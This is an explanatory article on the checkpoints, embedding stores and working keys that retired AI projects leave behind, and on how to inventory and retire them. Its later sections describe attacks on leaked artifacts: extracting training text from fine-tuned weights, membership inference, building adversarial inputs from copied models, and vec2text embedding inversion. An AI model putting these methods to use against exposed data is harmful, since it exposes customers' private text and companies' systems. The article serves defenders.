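# Orphaned model artifacts and stale credentials: how they are collected and how to retire them safely

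## What is left behind when a model is retired

An orphaned model artifact is a file from a machine-learning project that still exists, or that other systems still refer to, although nobody maintains it. A stale credential is a key, token or password that still works although its purpose or owner is gone. The two often occur together. When an AI project ends, its team usually shuts down the customer-facing service, which is a small part of what the project produced. Outsiders can copy the remaining files, use the keys that still work, and claim names that have become available.

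A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts using example data. An *artifact* is any file that a machine-learning project produces or needs, such as weights, datasets, configurations, logs and packaged programs. Retiring a model means taking it out of use. Following one model through its life is the easiest way to see why so many artifacts remain afterward.

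### One model, from training to retirement

Suppose a mail-order furniture company wants a model that drafts replies to customers who are returning items. The team takes a public model with seven billion weights, trains it further on four years of customer letters, and calls the result Returns-1. The example is invented, but it describes how real tools behave.

Training can run for days, and machines crash, so the training program regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights, sometimes with the state of the training. Hugging Face's *Trainer features*, a guide to a widely used training tool, explains that the tool saves a checkpoint at a fixed interval and keeps all of them unless the user sets a limit. To resume training, the tool also needs the state of the optimizer, the part of the program that calculates how far to move each weight. At two bytes per weight, the weights of Returns-1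 take up 14 gigabytes. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two more numbers per weight, which at four bytes each adds 56 gigabytes. Twenty checkpoints take up 1.4 terabytes, of which the company will use 14 gigabytes. The user can set the tool to keep only the best checkpoint or leave out the optimizer state, but it does neither by default.

If a cluster shuts down a job while it is saving a checkpoint, part of a model is left in a folder that looks much like other checkpoint folders. Hugging Face notes that a marker file stays in the folder to show that the save is incomplete, but the training tool does not check for it.

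The machine that did the training disappears. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* describes a set-up in which the tool first writes checkpoints to a temporary disk, then uploads them in the background to a *bucket*, a named container for files in a cloud storage service. The system deletes the temporary disk when the job ends, but the bucket remains after the most visible reminder that it exists is gone.

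The team trains a dozen *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Each training run sends its logs to an experiment tracker, a service that records settings and results. Some of those logs probably contain sample letters, because the engineers wanted to see the drafts.

The team then enters one checkpoint in a *model registry*, a service that stores models under names and versions for people and programs to fetch. A model's name often has the form Author/ModelName, and the author part is its *namespace*. The company also publishes a smaller version on Hugging Face's public registry, and strangers can then write that name into their own programs. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular Hugging Face models, cites research that traced links from model repositories to the GitHub projects using them, and describes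 the repositories as "not just storage locations for model weights". Careful users *pin* the model, which means fetching one exact version fixed by its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Without pinning, a user gets whatever the name points to that day.

To deploy Returns-1, the team builds a *container image*, a ready-to-run package of the program, its files and its settings, stored in layers. The service also looks up similar past cases, so the team turns every old letter into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings are stored in a *vector database*, which finds the ones most similar to a query. All of this needs *credentials*, also called secrets. One key opens the bucket, another opens the database, and a third gives access to a paid outside service. A contractor in a hurry pastes the database key into a notebook, a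 document that mixes code with its results. Once customers arrive, the service also keeps logs of their requests.

Nine months later the team builds Returns-2, which uses a different model to compute embeddings. Embeddings from two different models are generally not comparable, so the team fills a second database and keeps the first unchanged in case something goes wrong. The team also issues new keys. Proper *rotation* means replacing a credential and then *revoking* the old one, which makes it stop working at the service that issued it. The team doesn't revoke the old keys because nobody is sure what else uses them.

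When somebody finally retires Returns-1, the clean-up takes several steps if the model ran on SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running models. AWS's *Delete Endpoints and Resources* gives separate instructions for removing the endpoint's configuration and the model. According to *DeleteModel*, AWS's reference page for the command that removes the model, the command deletes only the model's entry in SageMaker. The model's files, the code that ran it and the access role (a set of permissions that a program can take on) all remain. This design is sensible because other services may share the same files or role. But the command returns only a success code and an empty message, so an operator who sees the model disappear from the list can't tell from this whether the 1.4 terabytes in the bucket are still there.

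### Why AI projects leave more than ordinary software

Ordinary software projects also leave behind old servers, test accounts and forgotten passwords. The argument that AI projects leave more behind is based partly on evidence and partly on reasoning.

The evidence is strongest for file size. Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, allows 30 seconds by default for an orderly shutdown. Hugging Face warns that this is typically too short to save a larger model, and gives an example in which saving takes two minutes. Files that large fit badly into a code repository, so teams probably keep them in storage buckets instead, away from code review and the record of who changed what.

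*Studying, Identifying, and Fixing Hidden Technical Debt in AI-Intensive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) found that fewer than 15% of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face have a development repository on GitHub. Someone who comes across the weights of one of the others has no GitHub history to help them find who is responsible for it. Some of those teams surely keep their code elsewhere or in private, so the low figure is evidence of a limited public record, not of neglect.

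The number of experiments is harder to document because failed runs are mostly unpublished. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites earlier work that found exponential growth in the number of models on Hugging Face. It also cites a study in which maintainers changed weights less, and documentation and settings relatively more, later in a model's life. Both findings concern published models. If teams publish one result out of many attempts, unpublished models outnumber published ones, but this is an inference. Documentation also gives little help in distinguishing models still in use from abandoned ones. The study that produced the 15% figure found that model cards, the pages that describe a model's purpose and limits, typically get only minor updates, so a card that has not changed for a year could belong to either kind.

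Two other reasons are plausible, but no counts support them. Researchers who want to try an idea quickly often use a personal account or key because they would have to request a shared one and wait for it. When they leave, the team loses its knowledge of the account. Models also go out of date quickly, and a team that changes models twice a year goes through the sequence above twice a year, with new leftovers each time. None of the studies above directly compares AI projects with ordinary software.

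### Exposed, orphaned, stale

Three easily confused conditions call for different remedies. An item is *exposed* if outsiders can reach it, *orphaned* if nobody looks after it, and *stale* if it still works but should not.

Each condition needs a different check. An administrator can check whether a bucket is exposed by trying to open it from outside without logging in. A bucket is orphaned if nobody with the authority to delete it would answer a message about it, which a scan can't determine. A key is stale if the service that issued it still accepts it but no current job needs it, and the second fact is usually harder to establish.

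Returns-1 has an example of each. The small public model is deliberately exposed and needs no fix as long as somebody maintains it. The twenty checkpoints are orphaned but not exposed, because they sit in a private bucket that everyone has forgotten. The lead engineer knows the old storage key is in their password manager, and no outsider can see it, but the key is stale because it still opens the bucket.

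The contractor's notebook is worse. The contractor put it in a public code repository and has since left, so it is both exposed and orphaned. It also contains a stale database key that still works. Making the repository private would end the exposure, but anyone who had already copied the key could still use it. Revoking the key would block their access to the database but leave the rest of the notebook public, perhaps including some customers' letters. Assigning the notebook an owner would not change outsiders' access until the owner acted.

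### What can go wrong

The harms come in three kinds, and the order of the clean-up work follows from the differences between them.

Files left behind when a model is retired can still be copied and read. Someone who copies the checkpoints of Returns-1 can run the model on their own machines, outside the company's usage limits and logging. Datasets and request logs may contain customers' words verbatim. Closing the bucket prevents further copying but does not affect copies already made.

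Unlike a copied file, a working key lets its holder open further systems, change or delete data, and run up a bill in the company's name. This harm continues for as long as the key works. Revoking the key prevents further harm, which is a good reason to deal with keys early.

Abandoned names can be taken over. Suppose the company deletes its public model and closes its account, but other people's programs still request the model by name. If the registry lets a newcomer claim that name, those programs will fetch whatever the newcomer puts there. Unlike a leak of the company's files, this delivers an attacker's files to anyone who still depends on the name, possibly including the company's own forgotten scripts. Deletion keeps others from reading leftover files but can also free the name for someone else to claim, so protecting the files and the name need to be planned together. Users who have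 pinned the original version are safe from the swap, because a different file has a different hash and the fetch fails.

### How MITRE ATLAS classifies the problem

The usual reference for naming attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics (what they want to achieve), their techniques (how they achieve it) and mitigations against them, and reports that it has moved to monthly releases. The July 2026 version lists three techniques that are directly relevant to what a retired model leaves behind (MITRE, 2026).

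| Technique | Tactic it serves | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Resource Development | Searches public cloud storage, public-facing services, and software and data repositories | Realized |
| Discover AI Artifacts | Discovery | Searches private sources, such as container registries and model collections | Demonstrated |
| AI Artifact Collection | Collection | Gathers models, datasets and records of a model's use, to steal them or to prepare another attack | Realized |

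The last column grades the evidence. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" if it has worked for an actual attacker in a real incident. A single incident is enough for the top grade, so the grade does not indicate how often a technique is used. MITRE grades Acquire Public AI Artifacts as Realized, but grades its three subdivisions, which cover datasets, models and the configuration files of AI agents, only as Demonstrated. None of the three descriptions in the table separates retired material from material in use, so ATLAS supports the claim that attackers gather AI artifacts but does not show that they favour abandoned ones.

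Where a leftover falls in this scheme depends on whether it is exposed. Anyone who searches can find checkpoints in a public bucket, but an attacker has to gain access and look around to find them in a private one. MITRE adds that attackers are particularly interested in artifacts associated with the victim, because these may represent what the victim runs in production. The same reasoning applies to a retired model if its successor was built from it, as successors often are.

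MITRE names software repositories, container registries, model repositories and object stores (the cloud services that hold buckets) as common sources for collection. Returns-1 left something in all four. The list leaves out experiment trackers, vector databases and notebooks, which MITRE mentions as likely targets elsewhere in the catalogue, under the tactic of moving from one system to another. Returns-1 left material in those as well.

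Other entries cover keys and abandoned names. Agent configuration files can contain credentials for outside services, according to the entry on those files. An entry on internet domains describes attackers who buy expired domains that a dataset still lists, then serve poisoned examples from them.

The catalogue offers fewer defences for the end of a model's life. MITRE assigns each of the 35 mitigations numbered M0000 to M0034 to one or more project phases, which run from "Business and Data Understanding" to "Monitoring and Maintenance" and don't include retirement. The closest match is a mitigation for AI agents that act on a user's behalf, which includes decommissioning the agent once nobody needs it. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of countermeasures, does not fill the gap either, because MITRE's page on the *AI Artifact Collection* technique has no defensive links yet.

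## Making an inventory of forgotten registries, buckets and servers

MITRE's catalogue lists the kinds of places that attackers search. A team that wants to retire a model needs the addresses of the actual places, because nobody can delete a bucket or revoke a key that they don't know about. The work is easiest if the team starts with the places that have the best records and ends with those that have the worst. It first lists the accounts and registries that the company administers, then the buckets and servers inside them, and then whatever people set up unofficially. It fills in the details of each item only after the list is complete, because examining one bucket can take an afternoon and delay the rest of the list.

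An item in the inventory is anything that one person could make a single decision about. The twenty checkpoints of Returns-1, the furniture company's retired model, are in one bucket and will probably all be handled the same way, so they count as one item.

### Accounts and registries

The first list covers every account that could hold model artifacts or credentials, including cloud accounts, organisations on model registries and code-hosting sites, container registries, and paid AI services. Most companies have a single sign-on system, which lets staff log in to many services with one account. Its settings show every connected service, but not those where somebody signed up with an email address and password. Invoices and card payments reveal some of those, though not the free ones. Searching company mail for sign-up confirmations may find a few more.

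The team then lists the entries in each registry. They should use an account with permission to view every entry, because many services silently omit entries the account can't view.

A model registry typically shows names, versions and upload dates, but it is a less reliable guide to which files are in storage. As with SageMaker, the list can be empty while the bucket is full. Lists of container images can also be incomplete. When someone uploads a new image under an old name, many registries keep the earlier image without a tag, so a list of tagged images omits it.

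### Buckets and servers

Cloud providers keep a record of each bucket, disk, database and server in an account. Many of these records are split by region, meaning where the data centre is located, so an administrator who checks only the home region will miss a server that an engineer started elsewhere because graphics processors were available there. The record usually includes a name and a creation date, but rarely the purpose.

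The bill is a useful second source because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering the right region. Idle servers are easy to spot on it, since a machine with a large graphics processor can cost hundreds of dollars a month or more. Forgotten storage is harder to spot because it costs so little. At around two cents per gigabyte, the 1.4 terabytes of Returns-1 cost about $30 a month, which few managers would query. Summary bills also combine charges by type of service, so the team needs the detailed version to trace a charge to a particular bucket.

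Neither source covers a provider that the team forgot to put on the first list. This matters for Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) lists the networks with the most exposed copies, including Amazon's cloud with 1,686 and three smaller hosting companies, Hetzner with 1,004, OVH with 773 and Contabo with 634. An engineer can rent a server from any of them with a credit card. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a study of reachable Ollama servers, points out that self-hosted models lack the central monitoring of a hosted service. There may therefore be no usage page where an administrator would notice such a server.

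### What the official lists miss

The next search covers resources that people created for good reasons outside the official accounts. Code is the best place to start, because a training program that logs to an experiment tracker needs the tracker's address, and a script that saves checkpoints needs the bucket's name. Searching the team's code and settings for these addresses and names finds places that nobody mentioned, but it misses files that someone uploaded by hand.

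Personal accounts are harder to inventory. The team can search public registries for the project's name and the names of former members, but it can't see private repositories, and the company may have no right to enter them. For those, the team can only ask the owners and record their answers. Former members may still reply to a friendly email, particularly one that asks a narrow question, such as where the demonstration for the March meeting ran.

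The inventory should list forks, which are copies of a code repository under somebody else's account, separately, because a public fork on GitHub stays public when the owner makes the original private. Demo apps, small web pages where visitors can try a model, often stay online after the meeting they were built for. Contractors may have kept working files in their own storage, and the contract, if it is still on file, should name the person to ask.

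Tool servers for AI agents are a newer kind of leftover. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets an AI system call outside tools, for example to read files or query a database. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* explains that such servers generally belong on a local machine or inside a trusted network, and that the standard does not require a login. A developer may start one for a quick test and forget it. If the machine has a public address, strangers can ask the server for its list of tools.

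The team will find some keys while making the inventory and should note where they are, but finding them all takes a separate, more systematic search.

### Four facts about each item

Once the list has stopped growing, the team records four things about every item: owner, last use, public reach and contents.

Cloud records may name an item's creator, which is a start for finding the *owner*, but the creator may have left or may be an automated account that creates everything. The inventory should list "nobody has asked yet" and "we asked and nobody claimed it" as different entries, because only the second is evidence that an item is orphaned.

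*Last use* is the field that people most often get wrong. Storage services show when a file last changed, but a finished checkpoint never changes, so that date does not show whether a program loaded it this morning. The team needs a log of reads, and the large cloud providers generally do not log reads of individual files until the customer turns this on. If nobody did, the earlier reads are lost, and the team can only start logging and wait. A backup program that reads every file every night can also make unused files look used.

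The inventory should record which person or program used each item, as well as when. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 exposed Ollama servers in a scan on 10 November 2026, according to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), Rapid7 found model names that it interpreted as evidence of unauthorised activity. This is an inference from the names, but if it is even partly right, a busy server may be one that its owner forgot and strangers now use.

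For *public reach*, the team tests each item from outside the company's network without logging in, and records the test date. Reading the settings is not enough. WotNot, a chatbot company, changed a bucket's access policy for one use and says it failed to check thoroughly who could then reach it. Bitdefender's *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records* reports that the company took more than two months to close the bucket after researchers first tried to warn it.

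An outside test can also miss storage that blocks anonymous visitors but opens for anyone with a special link. In July 2020, a Microsoft researcher contributing to open-source AI models put such a link in a public code repository, exposing 38 terabytes of private data. Nobody noticed for nearly three years, according to ITPro's *Microsoft mishap leaves 38TB of private data exposed for three years*. Any competent inventory would have included the bucket without revealing the link, so the team also has to search its public code for storage links.

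*Contents* can be a single line at this stage, such as "returns checkpoints, 20" or "customer letters, four years". For an open server, the line describes what is there now, which may differ from what the team left. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* warns that outsiders can delete the models on an open Ollama server, load others, or create new ones with their own instructions.

### How much AI infrastructure stands open

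Outside surveys suggest how often the public-reach test comes back positive. A scanning company connects to a very large number of internet addresses, recognises programs by how they respond, and counts them. The security-scanning company Censys did this for its *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) and found more than 294,000 addresses exposing one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Underhill (2026) reported the rise on 23 July in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*.

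The increase is probably real, though its size is less certain. The preview doesn't give the number of tools that Censys could recognise in October, and learning to recognise another tool would raise the total without any new server. Counts of a single tool mostly avoid this problem. Over the same nine months, the number of addresses running Langflow, a program for assembling AI applications, rose by 169%, and the number running LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to several AI providers, rose by 97%. The count of AI tools could also include false hits, such as decoys. In August Censys re-examined its separate count of industrial control systems and removed some hosts that it decided were likely not real devices.

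None of this establishes how many of the 294,000 would let a stranger in. A server that shows a login page is reachable, and so is one that hands over everything. Undated figures from Intruder, a security company, show how far apart the two counts can be:

| Tool | What it does | Reachable | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs language models | 5,200+ | 1,652 | about 32% |
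| Langflow | Assembles AI applications | 300+ | 25 | about 8% |
| Flowise | Assembles AI applications | 2,650+ | 92 | about 3% |
| Open WebUI | Provides a chat page | 12,000+ | 24 | about 0.2% |

The spread most likely comes from what each tool does when first installed. Ollama has no login of its own, while Open WebUI asks the first user to create an account. If that explanation is right, whoever makes the inventory can use the tool's name as a rough guide to which servers to test first.

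According to September 2026 figures in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026), researchers at Mysterium VPN, a privacy company, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. An endpoint is an address where a program accepts requests, and an HTTP gate is a check that the web server makes before it sends anything. Many tools instead send a page and ask for the password there. A test for HTTP gates could well count such a tool as ungated, so the other 98% were not necessarily all open to everyone. The total is also about an eighth of the Censys figure from two months earlier, more likely because the two companies searched for different things than because the number of exposed endpoints fell.

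A login may protect very little. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or needed no login at all. Some software flaws also let an attacker bypass the login. When Intruder sampled installations of one AI tool, over 90% had serious known flaws. A week later someone had discovered a new flaw, and none of the installations had the fix. Whether a server is reachable, whether it is open without a login and whether it is vulnerable therefore need separate checks, because a server that requires a login can still be vulnerable.

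Counts from different scanners also make poor trend lines. For Ollama alone:

- Cisco's Talos team found just over 1,100 exposed servers in September 2025.
- LeakIX found about 12,000 in February 2026.
- A researcher found roughly 25,000 in April 2026.
- Rapid7 found 7,675 in November 2026.

AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) describes the change from the first figure to the third as a 22-fold increase. But the networking company Tailscale notes that the Talos researchers found most of their servers within ten minutes, so their search seems more like a quick demonstration than a census. Treating all four figures as a trend would also mean believing that two-thirds of the servers disappeared over the summer. The count also depends on the unit. Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers on 8,758 addresses, according to Backlist's *Censys found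 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026), so counting servers instead of addresses gives a result over 40% higher.

Fewer figures are available for the other stores that a retired model leaves behind. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* reports that TrendAI Research identified 2,500 exposed servers running Chroma, a vector database, between September and December 2025. OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) describes an earlier incident in which open vector databases leaked emails, financial records and keys. The owners have since secured most of those databases. Counts for container registries and for experiment trackers such as MLflow are scarce.

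*What's Inside the World's Open Buckets* (Zukas, 2026) presents Mysterium VPN's survey of storage buckets that anyone can open. Security Affairs' *19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet. No Password Required* reports that the survey found 535,480 buckets whose contents anyone can list. They hold 19.6 billion files, including 685,000 credential files and nearly a million database dumps. The buckets belong to all sorts of businesses, not just AI projects, and some are surely public on purpose.

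Scanning can't show how much of this is abandoned. The closest evidence is from Talos, which found that about 80% of the Ollama servers it identified had no models available. An empty server might be a leftover, a new installation, or one that its owner loads with models when needed. The inventory has to start inside the company because the owner knows which it is.

### The 302.ai exposure

A case from October 2026 shows how much data a single missed bucket can hold. 302.ai is an intermediary through which customers use models from several AI companies. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found that one of its storage buckets, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, was open to the public. The bucket held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the data went offline after the researchers contacted the company.

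Images took up nearly 9 terabytes, videos 7.7 and audio 5.6. The remaining files, roughly half a terabyte, included the most sensitive material, which was more than 144,000 chat logs with users' prompts and the model's replies, and over 26,000 ZIP files of conversation data and attachments. Some logs contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. Because the logs made up less than 1% of the files, an administrator who sampled a few dozen at random and recorded the contents as "generated media" might easily have missed them. Sampling by file type and by folder is therefore worthwhile.

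Several logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. A list of the manufacturer's own buckets would not have included them, because they were in a supplier's storage. This is a good reason to include AI intermediaries in the first inventory, alongside the cloud accounts, and to ask each one what it keeps.

Cybernews could not be certain how the bucket came to be open, but thought it was probably an accident. Tech Times UK does not report how long it was exposed. The researchers found no evidence that anyone malicious had opened or downloaded the files, but outsiders normally can't see a bucket's access log, so this is weak evidence that no one did. If 302.ai was logging reads at the time, it could check. There is also no sign that the bucket was orphaned, since the company was in business and presumably using it.

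### Forty items at the furniture company

Suppose the furniture company makes its inventory in November, a few months after retiring Returns-1. The numbers are invented.

The accounts and registries yield 11 items: six entries in the private model registry, three sets of container images and two public models. Cloud records add 14: nine buckets, two vector databases and three servers. The detailed bill adds three more, all in a region where nobody had looked. The team then searches its code, writes to former colleagues and finds 12 others: four experiment-tracker projects, three forks of a public code repository, two demo apps, two repositories in personal accounts and the contractor's storage folder. The inventory now has 40 items, and the last 12 were on no official list.

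Next, the team asks who owns each item. After two weeks, people have claimed 25 items and 15 remain unclaimed. The team turned on read logging in August, so it can also sort the items by whether anyone used them in the past 90 days.

| | First sort | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, in use | 18 | 19 |
| Owner, not in use | 7 | 7 |
| No owner, in use | 4 | 4 |
| No owner, not in use | 11 | 10 |
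| Total | 40 | 40 |

The 18 items with an owner and recent use can stay for now. The owners of the seven idle items have to explain why they still need them. The four items in use without an owner are the awkward ones. One is a container image that Returns-2 fetches whenever it restarts, so deleting it would do no visible harm until the next restart, when the new service would fail. Another is the old vector database, which a forgotten script queries every night.

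One of the 11 items with neither an owner nor any recent use is still needed, so it isn't safe to retire. It is a bucket with a single checkpoint and a set of test letters. Nothing in it has changed for 22 months, and the log, which covers only the 90 days from August to November, shows no reads. But every January the finance department runs a job that loads this checkpoint to estimate how many items customers will return, and the estimate goes into the annual accounts. Cutting off access for a month to see who complains would have revealed this use only if the month was January.

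The team catches the mistake because, before deleting anything, it searches the company's job scheduler for the names of all 11 items and finds one. If someone in finance had run the job by hand, the search would have missed it. It is safer to keep read logs for 13 months and, until the logs go back that far, to ask departments with yearly duties whether they use an item. Finance takes over the bucket, so the bucket moves to the first row of the table.

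Last, the team tests all 40 items from outside. Eight respond without a login: the two public models (as intended), the three forks, both demo apps and the old vector database. Five of the eight have no owner, including a fork that contains the contractor's notebook.

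## Judging what an abandoned checkpoint or embedding store gives away

Eight of the furniture company's forty items, including the old vector database, can be reached without a login. To decide how much that matters, the team has to know what someone could do with each kind of file. Datasets and request logs are easy to judge because anyone who opens them can read them. Tests since 2023 suggest that weights and embeddings are not safe to leak either, though people often assume they are because they are just long lists of numbers. The results vary a lot with the length of the original text and with what else an outsider has.

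### Copying the model and recovering its training text

To run Returns-1, a stranger needs its weights, a short configuration file that describes its structure, and its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). These are usually in the same folder, and a container image may also hold all three. MITRE describes a 2023 case in which researchers at the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 misconfigured private container registries on the open internet. Images in them contained more than 1,000 different AI models, which anyone could download.

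If a stranger obtains a model like Returns-1, exposing customers' letters is probably a greater loss than losing the model. The base model was already public, but the company trained it further on four years of those letters, and the stranger may be able to extract some of them.

Training pushes the weights towards predicting the training text, so a model trained on the same letter several times can learn to reproduce parts of it. *Extraction* means getting the model to do this. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, contributes to extraction. The study used LLaDA-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and the Enron emails, a public collection of internal mail from a defunct energy company. Before fine-tuning, all four of the study's extraction methods had a precision near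 zero, meaning almost nothing they produced was correct. After five passes through the emails, precision was between 18% and 35%. The near-zero precision before fine-tuning makes it unlikely that LLaDA had already memorized the emails, which have been public for years.

These figures don't transfer directly to Returns-1. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills gaps in a text, while most language models write from left to right. Five passes may also be more than a given team uses. Precision is the share of the output that is correct, not the share of the emails that were recovered. Still, a team that fine-tuned on private letters should assume that some of them are recoverable until it has tested its own model.

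*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that open-weight models repeat many of the prompts from their later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The attack uses the markers that show whose turn it is in a chat, which appear in training examples only in those later stages. A hosted service normally adds the markers itself, but someone with the weights can place them freely and so steer the model towards text from those stages. The study also counts close imitations of the training data as a leak, because a company's patterns and templates can be as valuable as the exact wording. Imitations can also expose private information, since a paraphrased complaint about a cot that collapsed on a named date could still identify the family.

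### Testing whether a record was in the training data

*Membership inference* is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker scores the record and answers yes if the score is above some threshold. A simple score is how well the model predicts the text, but any model predicts a polite two-line letter well, whether or not it was trained on that letter.

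*LoRA-Leak* (2025) collects fifteen such attacks on fine-tuned models and improves several of them by using the public base model for comparison. As an invented example, suppose Returns-1 has an average loss of 1.2 on a letter, where loss measures how badly a model predicts the text. If the base model's loss on the same letter is 1.3, the letter is just ordinary text. If it is 2.6, fine-tuning made the letter much easier to predict, and Returns-1 was probably trained on it or something very similar. This comparison makes a fine-tuned model easier to test when its base model is public.

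The attacker must already have the record, or a good guess at it, so they learn only that it was in the set. For the furniture company, this reveals that someone once returned a sofa, but for a model trained on an addiction clinic's letters, membership would itself be confidential. The test also makes extraction more useful, since an attacker can run it on extracted text to sort likely real passages from invented ones.

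### Using old files against a model still in service

A leftover artifact can harm the systems that replaced it. MITRE describes a 2020 exercise in which the Microsoft AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, set out to disrupt an internal Azure service.

The team gathered information about the model behind the service. It then entered the network with a valid account, found the model file and the necessary training data, and copied both out by ordinary means. Working offline, it used them to design inputs that the model would get wrong. It used the live service only after designing the inputs, submitting them through an exposed interface to check that they worked. It then replayed them and achieved its goals.

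The team did the design work on its own machines, so the service's logs held no trace of it. A defender could have noticed the login, the copying of stored files or the last few requests. The copying came before any request to the live service, so a log of reads on old storage can give early warning of an attack on the new service. The case is limited as evidence because it was a friendly exercise and MITRE's account omits how many inputs the team tried and how many failed.

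Microsoft's team also had the model that was in service, whereas someone who finds Returns-1 has only a model related to Returns-2. Inputs designed to fool one model may not fool another, but some have worked even between models less closely related than these. In another of MITRE's cases from 2020, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an imitation of commercial translation services from their public output alone. They designed misleading inputs using the imitation and tried them on the real services. Google Translate and Systran changed words the researchers had targeted, produced vulgar text and dropped sentences.

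A stranger who finds only the training data can do something similar. MITRE's *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts* describes attackers who train a stand-in from data, model designs or pre-trained models that represent the target, then use it to develop attacks without interacting with the target. If the furniture company built Returns-2 from Returns-1, or from the same letters, the old files are a good starting point for a stand-in.

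This matters more if Returns-2 approves refunds by itself than if an employee reads every draft, because the employee may catch a letter designed to draw out a generous refund.

### Adapters, optimizer state, configurations and logs

An adapter file is small, but it contains everything that fine-tuning added. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves each large table of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables, so the model computes with *W* + *AB*. A 4,096 by 4,096 *W* holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *A* and *B*, with a width of 64, together hold about 524,000, or 3% as many. Anyone with the adapter can recreate the fine-tuned model by downloading the base model, if it is public. The dozen adapters of Returns-1 therefore need the same care as a dozen full models.

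A checkpoint reveals more about its training data when an earlier one is also available. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method that takes a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, and details such as the optimizer and the number of training steps, and searches for text that would be as effective for fine-tuning as the real data. The result can be a good substitute for the company's dataset without containing any of the real letters, so it threatens a trade secret more than a customer's privacy. Returns-1 meets these conditions because its base model is public and its configuration files give the training details. Twenty checkpoints would also divide the training into twenty shorter stretches, which might well make the search easier, but the study uses only the weights from the start and end of training.

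The optimizer state is the largest part of a saved checkpoint and the hardest to judge. For each weight, Adam stores two extra numbers, which are running averages of the weight's recent gradients and of their squares. Because the gradients are computed from the letters, these averages may contain traces of the text, but there is little evidence that anyone can recover letters from a saved state. The state certainly lets a thief continue the training from where the company stopped.

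Configurations and logs can be read without any special technique. A configuration usually names the base model, and often the encoder that computed the embeddings and the bucket that holds the data. These details may reveal little on their own but still make every other abandoned artifact easier to use. Training logs may contain sample letters word for word. Both configurations and logs can also contain keys, which require a separate search.

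### How an embedding turns back into text

An encoder *f* turns a text *x* into a vector *e* = *f*(*x*), which has the same number of values however long the text is. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Inversion* is the attempt to recover *x* from *e* by finding a text whose vector matches *e*. Cosine similarity measures the match and equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

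Trying every text is impossible. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are about 10^143 texts of 32 tokens. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that an attacker who can use the encoder doesn't need to. Their method, vec2text, works like this:

1. The attacker runs millions of ordinary texts through the encoder and trains a language model on the pairs, so that it learns to write a text from a vector. Embedding five million passages cost about $35 at 2023 prices.
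2. Given a stolen vector *e*, this model writes a first guess, *x*₀.
3. The attacker runs the guess through the encoder, which gives *f*(*x*₀). The difference *e* − *f*(*x*₀) shows how the guess is off.
4. A second model, the corrector, takes the guess, both vectors and the difference, and writes a better guess, *x*₁. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the similarity stops rising.

In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess had the right name, country and month of birth but the wrong day, year and town, with a similarity of 0.85. The second guess corrected the year and added that the artist also paints. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the text exactly.

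Most of the exact recoveries depend on the corrections. In a test with 32-token texts, 50 rounds of correction raised the share of exact recoveries from 1.5% to 52%. A version that could rewrite its guesses but not run them through the encoder reached only about 4%. Keeping several candidate guesses at each round raised the best result to 92%. The attacker can also use step 3 to judge which recovered texts to trust, because a similarity of exactly 1 almost certainly means that the guess is the original.

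Other researchers have repeated and extended Vec2text, which is now three years old. Seputis, Li and colleagues (*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, 2025) reproduced its main results with the published models. Elaasar and Lopes (*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, 2026) trained new versions for current commercial encoders, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which produces vectors of 1,536 numbers.

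| Test | Encoder | Texts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base (open) | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92% |
| Seputis and colleagues | GTR-base (open) | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 94% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, 32 tokens | 61% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8% |
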